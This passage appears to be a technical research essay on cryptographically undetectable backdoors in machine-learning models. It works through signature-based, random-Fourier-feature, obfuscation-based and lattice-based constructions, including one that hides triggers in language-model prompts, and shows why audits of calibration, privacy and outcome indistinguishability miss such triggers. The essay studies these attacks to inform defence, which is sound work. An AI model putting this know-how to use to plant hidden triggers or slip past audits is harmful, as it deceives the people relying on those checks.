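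A second experiment, on voter turnout, shows how much accuracy depends on the class. The researchers made artificial populations that differed increasingly from the original. A predictor corrected with decision trees stayed accurate when the density ratio came from a decision tree, but made considerable errors when it came from a logistic formula. A predictor corrected with a linear method had low error overall. Ye and Li have since proved more general versions of the theorem under weaker assumptions, and they too conclude that success depends on how well the learned class of functions can represent the density ratio.

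If the link between applications and repayment also changes, as it might in a recession, only a weaker guarantee is possible. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) let the weight functions depend on the outcome as well as the input. If these functions include the density ratios of all the populations in question, no relabelling of the predictor's values (reading every 0.7 as 0.6, for instance) would improve it much in any of them. But a predictor that meets this stronger condition may not exist. If the outcome itself is a weight function, only a predictor that predicts every outcome perfectly would meet it.

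Universal adaptability thus lets the distribution of inputs vary, but only within limits fixed in advance. Looking at a single group $S$ is one such change of population. The density ratio is $1/\Pr[x\in S]$ inside the group and 0 outside, and the theorem reduces to the translation formula, which also divides by the group's probability. A new population concentrated on one application in a million has a density ratio of a million. If the bank has checked only weight functions between 0 and 1, with a tolerance of 0.01, the bound on the error is 10,000, which is too large to exclude any error. Someone who can write applications to a chosen specification can produce a far more concentrated population.

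## How can a trigger stay hidden from every efficient test?

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a version of their signature-based backdoor that uses no cryptography, because it already contains most of the mechanism. They then replace its weak part with a digital signature.

### A random checksum

Treat an application as a list of $d$ numbers. The planter divides the $d$ positions into $n$ groups and picks a random string of $n$ bits, $v=(v_1,\dots,v_n)$. For an application $x$, let $s_i(x)$ be 1 if group $i$ contains an odd number of non-negative entries, and 0 otherwise. The checksum passes when every group matches its bit:

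$$c_v(x)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad s_i(x)=v_i\ \text{ for all } i=1,\dots,n .$$

The backdoored network runs the clean network and the checksum side by side. If the checksum fails, it returns the clean network's answer. If the checksum passes, it returns the sign of one reserved entry, which the planter can set either way.

Any fixed application has a fixed string of $n$ parities, so it passes with probability $2^{-n}$, the chance that a random $v$ equals that string. Yet every application is close to one that passes, because changing the signs of at most $n+1$ entries is always enough. This takes at most one change per group to correct its parity and one for the reserved entry, and no entry changes in size.

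The lemma concerns an application chosen without knowing $v$. Once $v$ is fixed, a huge number of applications pass. Averaging the lemma over ordinary applications shows that the expected trigger mass is $2^{-n}$. The lemma also covers a searcher who can only submit applications and see the decisions. Each failed attempt rules out just one of the $2^n$ possible strings, so $q$ attempts succeed with probability at most $q/2^n$. For $n=128$ and a trillion attempts, that is about $3\times10^{-27}$. This bound holds however much computation the searcher does between queries, so it needs no hardness assumption.

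The protection disappears once someone looks inside the network, because it contains $v$. Anyone who reads $v$ can produce triggered applications as easily as Snoogle can. A large enough collection of triggered examples would also reveal $v$.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A signature scheme repairs this weakness, because the network then has to contain only the verification key. Goldwasser and colleagues split the input into three parts, $x=(w,y,\sigma)$. In the bank's case, $w$ is the bulk of the application, $y$ is a single bit, and $\sigma$ is a field of $n$ bits that nobody looks at closely, such as the last digits of some amounts. If $h$ is the clean model, the backdoored model is

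$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathsf{Verify}(\mathsf{vk},(w,y),\sigma)=\text{accept},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The key holder chooses the decision through $y$, signs $(w,y)$, and writes the signature into the last field. At most $n+1$ bits change.

Suppose that an efficient searcher $S$ could read the whole of $\tilde h$ and, with probability $p$, output an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. Then somebody who had only the public verification key could forge signatures as follows:

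1. Train a clean model $h$ with the honest procedure.
2. Combine $h$ with the verification key to form $\tilde h$, exactly as Snoogle would have done.
3. Run $S$ on $\tilde h$ and receive an input $(w,y,\sigma)$.
4. Output $(w,y)$ as the message and $\sigma$ as its signature.

The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the forgery succeeds whenever $S$ does. The forger is efficient because training and searching are both efficient. Since the signatures are unforgeable, $p$ must be negligible.

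The proof works even though $S$ reads the model, because the forger can build the entire model without the signing key, so reading it gives $S$ nothing the forger lacked. The forger also never requests a signature, although the definition of unforgeability allows it to. Goldwasser and colleagues use such requests to extend the proof to searchers who have already seen triggered inputs, a property they call non-replicability.

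The theorem also bounds how often ordinary applications are triggered. If they come from a distribution that can be sampled efficiently, drawing one is an efficient search, so it produces a triggered application with negligible probability.

An engineer who reads the model may still notice the signature verifier, which has no obvious use in a loan classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in this construction. They show that the verifiers of certain lattice-based signature schemes fit into a shallow neural network and look less out of place there, but could not prove that a reader would miss them.

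### Three claims that the word "undetectable" can cover

The signature construction shows why it helps to distinguish unfindability from undetectability, two claims that people often merge. Unfindability means that no efficient procedure without the key can produce a triggered input, even after reading the model. It is a guarantee in the sampler form, while black-box undetectability (against queries) and white-box undetectability (against reading the weights) are guarantees in the distinguisher form.

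Black-box undetectability follows from unfindability. Until a distinguisher submits a triggered input, it gets the same answers the clean model would give, so its advantage is at most the chance that one of its queries is triggered. That chance must be negligible, because otherwise the distinguisher could be used to find triggered inputs, which unfindability rules out. Black-box undetectability also follows from white-box undetectability, because anyone who has the weights can run the model to answer the queries.

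Unfindability and white-box undetectability do not imply each other. The signature construction is unfindable, but someone inspecting the model may see the signature verifier. Conversely, a backdoored model can be indistinguishable from an honest one while bad inputs are easy to find in both. White-box undetectability rules out an efficient search for bad inputs only if honestly trained models have no such inputs, in which case a successful search would reveal the backdoor.

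Goldwasser and colleagues explain what undetectable backdoors imply for adversarial robustness, the property that no small change to an input alters the decision. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. An undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a classifier in which every input has a nearby input with the opposite decision. No efficient test of the finished classifier could distinguish it from a robust one, so passing such tests would not establish robustness.

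*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) reports that black-box undetectable backdoors exist for any classifier, while white-box constructions cover only a limited class of models.

### A privacy guarantee that fails without any test noticing

The signature argument applies equally well to a training procedure. The bank may have promised its past borrowers that nobody can work out from the classifier whose records went into it. Differential privacy is the standard way to make this promise precise. A randomized training procedure $T$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and every set $E$ of possible models,

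$$\Pr[T(D)\in E]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[T(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

Auditors often check a privacy guarantee by submitting their own datasets and examining the models that come back. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, proved that no efficient audit of this kind can establish the guarantee. Their dishonest trainer starts from a private procedure and reserves a few bits of the dataset for a message and a signature. The trainer runs the private procedure unless the signature is valid, in which case it runs some other procedure, which may simply output the dataset.

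To see a result that the private procedure would not give, an auditor would have to forge a valid signature. The trainer therefore passes every efficient black-box audit, but its procedure is not private at all, because the definition of privacy covers every dataset, including the signed ones. Changing a few records can turn a signed dataset into an unsigned one, which the trainer handles privately, so the output can change completely.

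Bell and colleagues describe a second version that attacks the finished model. The trainer trains privately but puts the model behind an interface that returns the whole training dataset when a query carries a valid signature. This would be worse for the bank's borrowers, since anyone with the key could read their records at any time.

Accuracy is an average, so a rare trigger barely affects it, but a single triggered dataset is enough to break differential privacy. Black-box tests can give good evidence about an average, but they cannot rule out an exception that only someone with the key can trigger. Bell and colleagues conclude that the trainer has to prove facts about the training run.

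### Hiding the trigger in random weights

White-box undetectability requires a backdoor with no extra component for a reader to find. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random cosines and trains only the weights that combine them. The classifier is

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

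where honest training draws each vector $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and each shift $b_i$ uniformly, then learns the $w_i$ from data.

The planter follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks Gaussian, but the inner product $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ with a secret vector $k$, the trigger key, is almost exactly a whole number plus one half for every $i$. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the phase of every cosine by half a turn, and since $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, every term in the sum changes sign. The decision flips as long as the original sum was not too close to zero.

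The theorem states that if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient procedure can tell the two kinds of classifier apart, even with all the weights and the training data. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems are, roughly, to find its shortest vectors. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base much of post-quantum cryptography on them. The proof is another reduction. After choosing the $g_i$, both trainers perform the same efficient computation, so anyone who could distinguish the finished classifiers could distinguish the two distributions of $g_i$ and thereby solve the lattice problem.

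Because the trigger key is the same for every input, someone who sees an application before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get the key. This backdoor therefore lacks the non-replicability of the signature version.

Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They measure the key holder's advantage over an outsider by a ratio they call backdoor strength, which compares the best adversarial examples any efficient outsider can produce with those made with the key. A backdoor is meaningful only if the ratio exceeds 1. They report that the lattice construction has a strength below 1, which means an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

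Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested the opposite, because the key alters an input of dimension $d$ by only about $d^{\varepsilon}$, for a small $\varepsilon$ that the planter chooses, whereas natural adversarial examples require a change of about $\sqrt d$. But the $\sqrt d$ figure comes from a geometric argument that classifiers in general must have adversarial examples within that distance. The argument does not rule out that a particular classifier has much closer ones that are easy to find.

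### An implementation and what it tested

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the construction needs specialised cryptographic tools, and were able to build it with ordinary numerical software. Their main experiment used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key that involved 10 of them, and 1,200 random features. The backdoored classifier was correct on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, and a clean classifier was correct on 68.4%.

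Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of the predictions, while adding a random fake key flipped 48.9%. Under the theorem, the real key should almost always work. The researchers traced the shortfall to a parameter that left the inner products too far from the half-integers. After they corrected the parameter, the real key flipped 99.8% or 99.9% of predictions, depending on the sampling method, and the fake key still flipped about half.

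Collins and colleagues treat the fake key's result as a control, and it shows that the real key is special. But it also fits the criticism of the construction's strength, because if a random change flips about half of all predictions, an outsider with query access can try several changes. If the attempts succeed independently, ten would all fail only about once in a thousand times, so the key holder's advantage is mostly that the first attempt works.

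The evidence for undetectability is weaker. Six standard statistical tests on the weights and outputs found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, the researchers compared two clean models and again found no difference. This shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but gives little evidence about whether they would detect a real backdoor.

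None of the tests attacked the underlying lattice problem. The hardness results describe what happens as the dimensions grow, and Collins and colleagues caution that the sizes they tested, at most 128 coordinates with a key involving at most 40 of them, may not be cryptographically meaningful. They also did not test an adversary that adapts its queries to earlier answers. Using the backdoor could leave traces outside the model, because the key holder adds the same vector every time. A bank that logged applications might find the same offset recurring among unrelated customers.

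### Hiding the trigger by obfuscation

The random-feature theorem covers only one training method. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) obtain white-box undetectability for any training method, provided honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Developers might do so to protect trade secrets or private training data.

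One construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that any two of the same size and identical behaviour become computationally indistinguishable. An honest developer trains a network, converts it to a logical circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back to a network. A dishonest developer follows the same steps but inserts a trigger into the circuit before obfuscating it.

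Obfuscation alone does not hide the trigger, because the clean and backdoored circuits behave differently on triggered inputs. The proof closes this gap with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches $\lambda$ random bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient procedure can tell from truly random ones:

1. The backdoored circuit contains a stored string of $2\lambda$ bits, and fires only if part of the input is a seed that the generator stretches into that string.
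2. Replace the stored string with a truly random one. No efficient procedure can notice.
3. The generator has at most $2^\lambda$ possible outputs among the $2^{2\lambda}$ strings of that length, so with probability at least $1-2^{-\lambda}$ no seed matches the new string and the circuit can never fire.
4. The circuit now behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

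Adding a signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable. The same steps show that triggered inputs are unfindable. No triggered inputs exist after the third step, so a search that found one in the original circuit would distinguish that circuit from its replacement.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models, where the trigger is a message hidden in the wording of a prompt. Their results assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Cryptographers have candidate constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation based on well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that these are still far too slow for practical use. The condition on honest developers matters just as much, because if other suppliers sent the bank ordinary networks and Snoogle sent an obfuscated circuit, the format alone would give the bank reason to be suspicious.

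### Closeness that does not depend on computation

The backdoored networks that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 are statistically close to honest ones, so their result does not depend on limiting the detector's computing power. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest advantage that any distinguisher can have. The result applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

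- The first layer is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses $n$ inputs to a smaller number $m$ and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a bounded factor. No later layer may compress its input.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

This backdoor, unlike the signature and random-feature backdoors, lets the key holder change an input a great deal while the output stays almost the same. The secret is a vector $z$ with entries of $\pm 1$ that the first layer maps almost to zero. For any input $x$, the network therefore gives almost the same output on $x$ and $x+z$, although the two inputs are $\sqrt n$ apart. In a photograph, a change of one grey level per pixel would be invisible, so the image demonstration used a scaled-up copy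 of $z$. Such an attack could make a system that compares images or faces accept a false match.

An outsider cannot find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close, provided that the standard lattice assumption known as learning with errors holds, as Bogdanov and colleagues prove. For this kind of backdoor, strength is the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap between the outputs on $x$ and $x+z$. Up to logarithmic and similarly small factors, the theorem gives

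$$\text{total variation distance}\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac mn},\qquad \text{strength}\ \gtrsim\ \frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, and leaving out constants, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength about $10^{27}/\beta$. Compressing the input more makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

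The two kinds of network are close because honest first layers already contain many vectors like $z$. Let $N(A)$ be the number of vectors with entries $\pm1$ that a matrix $A$ maps nearly to zero. A planter who picks $z$ first and then draws a matrix to suit it is more likely to end up with a matrix that has many such vectors, and the exact relation is

$$\rho_{\text{planted}}(A)=\rho_{\text{honest}}(A)\cdot\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]},$$

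where $\rho$ is the probability density and the average is over honest matrices. If every matrix had the same number of these vectors, the two distributions would be identical. Most of the proof consists of showing that $N(A)$ usually stays close to its average.

A simple test can detect planting with a small advantage. It sums the squares of all the entries in the first layer. For an honest network, this sum averages $mn$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$. Planting removes nearly all the variation in the direction of $z$, which lowers the average by almost $m$. In the example, the average drops by about 100 from a million, while the standard deviation is about 1,400, so the test has an advantage of roughly 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test, efficient or not, can beat this one by more than a logarithmic factor.

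Unlimited computation therefore barely helps the detector, but the remaining advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so these backdoors are not white-box undetectable under the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use. This small advantage matters if Snoogle sells many networks, because pooling the sums from 2,000 of them would raise it from 0.03 to almost 0.9 in the example.

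The experiments are still too small for the theorem to give a meaningful guarantee. In the image demonstration, the first layer compressed 784 pixel values to 256, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57 and puts the guaranteed strength below 1. The researchers leave the actual distance for future work.

In a separate test with $n=100$ and $m$ between 10 and 30, the first layer shrank the planted vector to a length of about $10^{-10}$, while the shortest length found by three fast search methods was between 0.03 and 0.13. That suggests a strength of around a billion. But Bogdanov and colleagues planted a much stronger secret than the closeness theorem allows, so a detector with unlimited time could recognise these matrices. They think it plausible that no efficient detector could, but leave the question open.

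## Do these promises survive when a trigger is planted?

Suppose Snoogle trains an honest predictor of repayment that satisfies outcome indistinguishability, and then plants a trigger in it. The guarantee still holds almost unchanged, even against a distinguisher that has the trigger key, but it never covered triggered inputs. The derivation below uses only the definitions and does not come from a published paper.

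### Patching a distinguisher

Let $p$ be the honest predictor, with tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $T$ be the set of triggered inputs and $\tau$ the trigger mass. The planted predictor $p'$ equals $p$ outside $T$, and on $T$ it outputs any value the planter chooses, such as a repayment probability of 0.95.

Take any distinguisher $A$ that has access to $p'$. From it, build a distinguisher $B$ that has access only to $p$. $B$ runs $A$, but whenever $A$ would see a prediction for an input in $T$, $B$ replaces the honest value with the planted one. $A$ therefore behaves inside $B$ exactly as it would with $p'$. The rest takes three steps:

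1. On real records, $A$ with $p'$ and $B$ with $p$ output 1 equally often, because they do the same thing on every record.
2. Since $p$ fools $B$, the frequency with which $B$ outputs 1 changes by at most $\varepsilon$ when records simulated from $p$ replace the real ones.
3. Records simulated from $p$ and from $p'$ can differ only when the application lies in $T$. Swapping one kind for the other changes the frequency by at most the average distance between the two predictors, which is at most $\tau$.

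Adding these up gives

$$\Big|\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[A(x,y;p')=1]-\Pr_{(x,\tilde y)\sim D(p')}[A(x,\tilde y;p')=1]\Big|\ \le\ \varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\,|p(x)-p'(x)|\ \le\ \varepsilon+\tau .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\tau=2^{-128}$, planting the trigger raises the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.01 plus about $3\times10^{-39}$.

The argument works at all four access levels, but the cost of the patch differs:

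- With no access, $A$ never sees a prediction, so $B$ is simply $A$.
- With sample access, $B$ checks once whether the application is in $T$.
- With oracle access, $B$ makes this check for every query. The patch matters most here, because $A$ may query triggered inputs on purpose.
- With code access, $B$ has to show $A$ the description of $p'$. Since $p'$ is one fixed predictor, $B$ can have that description built in. Dwork and colleagues observe that wiring a fixed string into a circuit does not make the circuit larger.

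$B$ must belong to the class that $p$ fools, so the planted predictor is guaranteed against a slightly smaller class than the honest one. For example, suppose $p$ fools every oracle-access circuit with up to a million gates, and checking membership in $T$ takes 10,000 gates. A distinguisher that makes 20 queries then needs 200,000 gates of patching, so $p'$ is guaranteed to fool such distinguishers with up to about 800,000 gates. At the code-access level, the class must also allow for the extra length of $p'$.

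In general, the extra $\tau$ is unavoidable. Suppose $p$ is exactly right, triggered applicants never repay, and $p'$ gives them all a probability of 1. A distinguisher that outputs 1 exactly when the application is in $T$ and the outcome is 1 never outputs 1 on real records, but does so with probability $\tau$ on simulated ones. If the trigger were a pattern found in one ordinary application out of a thousand, planting it could raise the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.011. Cryptographic triggers are so rare that the increase is undetectable. Even if a distinguisher sees a million records at once, planting adds at most $10^6\,\tau$, or about $3\times10^{-33}$, to its advantage.

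### Why the key does not help

The derivation does not restrict what information $A$ can use. A trigger key is a string of bits that can be wired into a circuit, so a class of all circuits up to some size includes circuits that contain the key.

Such a distinguisher can detect the backdoor in $p'$ with certainty by turning an application into a triggered one, querying the predictor, and checking that the prediction jumps to 0.95. But its task is to decide whether the outcome attached to an ordinary application is real or simulated, and it has access to the same backdoored predictor in both cases, so detecting the backdoor doesn't help. For example, if it receives an application with a prediction of 0.8 and an outcome of "repaid", the key gives it no information about whether the customer really repaid or the outcome came from a simulated coin toss. The key could help only if the application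 happened to be triggered, which has probability $2^{-128}$.

The situation is different if the bounded class is a short list, such as a thousand decision trees. A guarantee for that list covers no distinguisher outside it, with or without a trigger. The bank could try to extend the list by adding a version of each distinguisher for every possible 128-bit key. By the estimate that Dwork and colleagues give, the number of records needed in each round of audit-and-update is proportional to

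$$\frac{\log(|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a misleading sample. With a thousand distinguishers and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, this is about 115,000 records, ignoring constants. Adding every key multiplies the size of the class by $2^{128}$, but the number of records rises only to about a million. The obstacle is running time, since a straightforward audit has to try each distinguisher in turn.

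The derivation applies when $p'$ equals $p$ outside a rare set, as it does for the checksum and signature backdoors. It does not apply to the random Fourier features backdoor, because the key flips the classification of nearly every input, which leaves no small set $T$ to patch. For that backdoor, one can use white-box undetectability instead. An efficient procedure with enough records can estimate the advantage of any given efficient distinguisher. If that advantage were noticeably larger against backdoored models than against clean ones, one could use the estimate to tell them apart, which the theorem rules out. This argument covers only distinguishers without the key.

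### The outcome game and the model game

The key is useless in the outcome game, which defines outcome indistinguishability and in which the distinguisher tries to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Anyone who has the key can expose a backdoor at once, but that belongs to the model game, which defines undetectability. There, the distinguisher tries to tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

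| | Outcome game | Model game |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Real or simulated outcomes | Clean or backdoored model |
| Predictor the distinguisher can examine | $p'$ in both cases | $p$ in one case, $p'$ in the other |
| Who chooses the inputs | The ordinary distribution | The distinguisher |
| Advantage without the key | At most $\varepsilon+\tau$ | Negligible, if the backdoor is undetectable |
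| Advantage with the key | At most $\varepsilon+\tau$ | Close to 1 |

In the model game, a distinguisher with the key can tell a backdoored model from a clean one with a single query. It takes an applicant whom the honest predictor gives a 10% chance of repaying, changes the last digits of the requested amount to activate the backdoor, and submits the application. A clean model will still output about 0.1, since those digits should hardly matter, while the backdoored one will output 0.95. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the distinguisher the model but not the key.

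A predictor can lose the model game badly and still do well in the outcome game. Anyone who reads the signature-based model may recognize it by its signature verifier, but the model still satisfies outcome indistinguishability with code access, because the derivation holds even when $A$ can read everything. A certificate of outcome indistinguishability, even at the strictest level, is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

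The two games differ in what the distinguisher compares and in who picks the inputs. The key is powerful in the full model game because the distinguisher can choose the inputs, as a weaker form of undetectability shows. Under what Goldwasser and colleagues call statistic-access undetectability, an observer still compares a clean model with a backdoored one, but learns only averages over the ordinary distribution, such as the average loss. If the averaged quantity lies between 0 and 1, its average can differ between $p$ and $p'$ by at most $\tau$, because the two models give different answers only on $T$. The key therefore does not help an observer who sees only these averages.

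### Triggered inputs as a group

An obvious remedy is to add the set $T$ of triggered inputs to the list of protected groups. The signature construction seems to allow this, because membership in $T$ is easy to check with the public verification key, which makes $T$ a legitimate group.

However, the error within a group is bounded only by the distinguisher's advantage divided by the group's probability. With an advantage of at most 0.01 and a trigger mass of $2^{-128}$, the bound is

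$$\frac{0.01}{2^{-128}}\approx 3.4\times10^{36}.$$

The gap between two average probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this bound doesn't rule out any possible gap. Suppose the triggered applicants would repay 10% of the time and $p'$ gives them a repayment probability of 0.95. The gap is then 0.85, and a bank that relied on $p'$ to lend to them would lose heavily, but the distinguisher built for the group has an advantage of only about $2.5\times10^{-39}$.

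An auditor could look at the triggered records directly instead of using the general bound. The table shows how many there would be for several trigger masses. Its last column gives the number of ordinary records needed to collect about 100 triggered ones, which is enough to estimate their repayment rate to within about 0.1.

| Trigger mass | Bound on the group's error at $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Expected triggered records in a million | Records needed for 100 triggered ones |
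|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 | 1,000 | $10^5$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^4$ | 1 | $10^8$ |
| $2^{-40}$ | $1.1\times10^{10}$ | $9\times10^{-7}$ | $1.1\times10^{14}$ |
| $2^{-128}$ | $3.4\times10^{36}$ | $2.9\times10^{-33}$ | $3.4\times10^{40}$ |

The bound is already useless for a trigger that fires on one application in a thousand, but a direct check would work well. A bank that received a million applications every second would wait about $10^{25}$ years for the first one that set off the cryptographic trigger.

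Practical audits give small groups even less influence. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) sort each group's members by predicted probability and find the range of predictions over which outcomes and predictions differ most. They compare this gap with the noise expected from a perfectly calibrated predictor in a group of that size, and report the worst group. The noise is proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, so among a million applicants, a group of 100 whose predictions are spread like everyone else's gets a hundredth of the weight of the whole population. A gap of 0.5 in that group counts as only 0.005 in the score.

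Guy and colleagues found that the metric became noisy without this weighting, because small groups produce large gaps by chance. They also suggest leaving out groups with fewer than about ten members. The triggered group would ordinarily have no members in the audit data, so it would never enter the calculation.

### When the key holder chooses the applications

The calculations so far assume that applications come from the ordinary distribution, but Snoogle's customers submit only triggered applications. Universal adaptability is the natural result to try, since it extends a predictor's guarantees to new populations. It assumes that applicants with identical applications are equally likely to repay in both populations. This is plausible here, because changing the last digits of the requested amount doesn't make a customer any more or less reliable.

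The trouble is the density ratio. If triggered applications arrive in the same proportions as they would by accident, the ratio is

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\tau}=2^{128}\approx3.4\times10^{38}\ \text{ for } x\in T,\qquad w(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the key holder favours some triggered applications over others, the ratio is even higher for the favoured ones, and the average ratio over the submitted applications is at least $1/\tau$. The theorem does not cover an application that would never ordinarily occur, because it has no finite ratio.

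Kim and colleagues write the density ratio in terms of the propensity score $\sigma(x)$, the chance that an application comes from the old population if both populations are equally likely beforehand. The ratio is then $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$, and for a triggered application $\sigma$ is about $3\times10^{-39}$. A model of ordinary differences between towns would not produce a score this small.

The theorem's guarantee then depends on which weight functions the bank has checked. Suppose it checked, to a tolerance of 0.01, functions with values between 0 and 1, including the one that equals 1 on $T$ and 0 elsewhere. The density ratio is $2^{128}$ times that function, so the bound on the error is $2^{128}\times 0.01$, again about $3.4\times10^{36}$.

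The bank could instead rely on the part of the theorem that allows an approximate density ratio and adds a penalty for the mismatch. If the approximation is the constant 1, meaning no change of population, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}|1-w(x)|=(1-\tau)+\tau\Big(\frac1\tau-1\Big)=2(1-\tau)\approx2 .$$

No other moderate choice helps much, because any approximation that stays far below $2^{128}$ on $T$ leaves a penalty of at least about 1, which is already the largest possible error in an average probability.

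Finally, the bank could include $w$ itself among its weight functions. The theorem would then give a bound of 0.01, but the bank would have to check that $|\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)(y-p'(x))]|\le0.01$, which means that $p'$ is right to within 0.01 on average over the triggered applications. Because $w$ is almost always 0 and very rarely enormous, its variance is about $2^{128}$, so estimating the average to within 0.01 would take on the order of $2^{128}/0.01^2$ records, or about $3\times10^{42}$.

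Propensity scoring fails here too, because in practice none of the old records is triggered. Every weight is 0, so the estimated repayment rate is 0 whether or not the customers repay. A predictor that does about as well as this method could still be badly wrong.

### Richer classes, relative error and floors

These failures might come from a poor choice of class or error measure, and a richer class of distinguishers might catch the trigger. The richest possible class contains all distinguishers, with no limit on running time. Dwork and colleagues point out that this class forces the predictor to be close to the true probabilities, even if the distinguishers have no access to the predictor. If no distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, the average distance between $p$ and $p^*$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, because one distinguisher can pick out all the applications where $p$ is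 too high and another all those where it is too low.

But that distance is still an average over the ordinary distribution. If a predictor equals $p^*$ everywhere except on $T$, its average distance from $p^*$ is at most $2^{-128}$. No distinguisher of any kind could have a larger advantage against it, yet the key holder could still obtain whatever prediction the planter built in. The bank cannot find the triggered inputs because its computation is limited, but a guarantee about averages would therefore leave them unprotected even if it covered opponents with unlimited time.

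Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter condition, prediction indistinguishability, but reject it as generally unachievable. Here the distinguisher receives a real outcome together with either the true probability or the predicted one. They show that if the application fully determines the outcome, one very simple distinguisher forces the average distance between $p$ and $p^*$ down to $\varepsilon$. A trigger with mass below $\varepsilon$ can pass this test too.

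Measuring error relative to group size is more promising, because it rules out the trigger in principle. Multicalibration limits the gap within each slice to $\alpha$ however rare the group is, and its exemption for small slices depends only on a slice's share of its own group. If $T$ is on the list and $p'$ gives every triggered input the same value, then $T$ is a single slice and the exemption doesn't apply. A predictor that gives 0.95 to people who repay 10% of the time therefore violates the definition.

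No realistic set of ordinary records could confirm that a predictor satisfies this definition. With $\alpha=0.1$, ten predicted values and a rarest group of probability $2^{-128}$, outcome indistinguishability would have to hold to within a tolerance of about $3\times10^{-42}$. Under the general estimate, the number of records needed grows as one over the square of the tolerance, so the bank would need more than $10^{83}$. Waiting for triggered applications and counting repayments would take fewer records, but still about $3\times10^{40}$.

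For this reason, practical versions of multicalibration set a minimum size for the pieces they cover. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) divides the population into about $1/\varepsilon$ pieces, one for each predicted value, and requires accuracy only on pieces with probability at least $\gamma$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=10^{-6}$, there are about 100 pieces, and the exempt ones together contain at most about one applicant in ten thousand. A trigger with mass $2^{-128}$ is easily small enough to fall within that exemption. The bank could lower the minimum to $2^{-128}$, but the bound on the size of the circuit that computes the pieces is polynomial in $1/\gamma$, and $1/\gamma$ would then be about $3.4\times10^{38}$. The bank would also need more records, because a piece that rare almost never appears in the data.

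Lowering the floor may not be enough, because triggered inputs need not form a piece of their own. If the planter chooses 0.95 and a tenth of ordinary applicants also receive 0.95, the triggered inputs make up about $3\times10^{-38}$ of a large piece whose average is almost exactly right. This version of the definition averages the error of a group inside a piece over the whole piece, so even listing $T$ as a group would not reveal the problem. To exclude the trigger, the bank would need a relative-error guarantee for $T$ itself, which would require the enormous number of records.

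The calculation changes if the bank's records include triggered applications. Suppose Snoogle's customers start using the trigger and make up one applicant in a thousand. The bank's next million records will then include about 1,000 triggered ones. If the bank does not have $T$ on its list, it will probably notice nothing, because a gap of 0.85 among a thousandth of the applicants shifts the overall average by only 0.00085. If it has the verification key and checks $T$ as a group, it will immediately see that these customers were supposed to repay 95% of the time but repaid only 10% of the time. By then, about 900 of the thousand loans will have gone unpaid. A bank that knew what the verification key was for could have avoided these losses without any repayment records by refusing every application with a valid signature.

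## Is a key holder inside or outside the class of efficient procedures?

Suppose a bank has a safe with a random four-digit code. A guess chosen before the bank sets the code has one chance in 10,000 of opening the safe, but once the code is set, one of the 10,000 possible guesses is certain to open it.

A guarantee that no efficient sampler finds a triggered application is ambiguous in the same way. Write $k$ for the trigger key, $M_k$ for the model that contains its trigger, and $T_k$ for the set of triggered inputs. One version of the guarantee fixes the sampler first:

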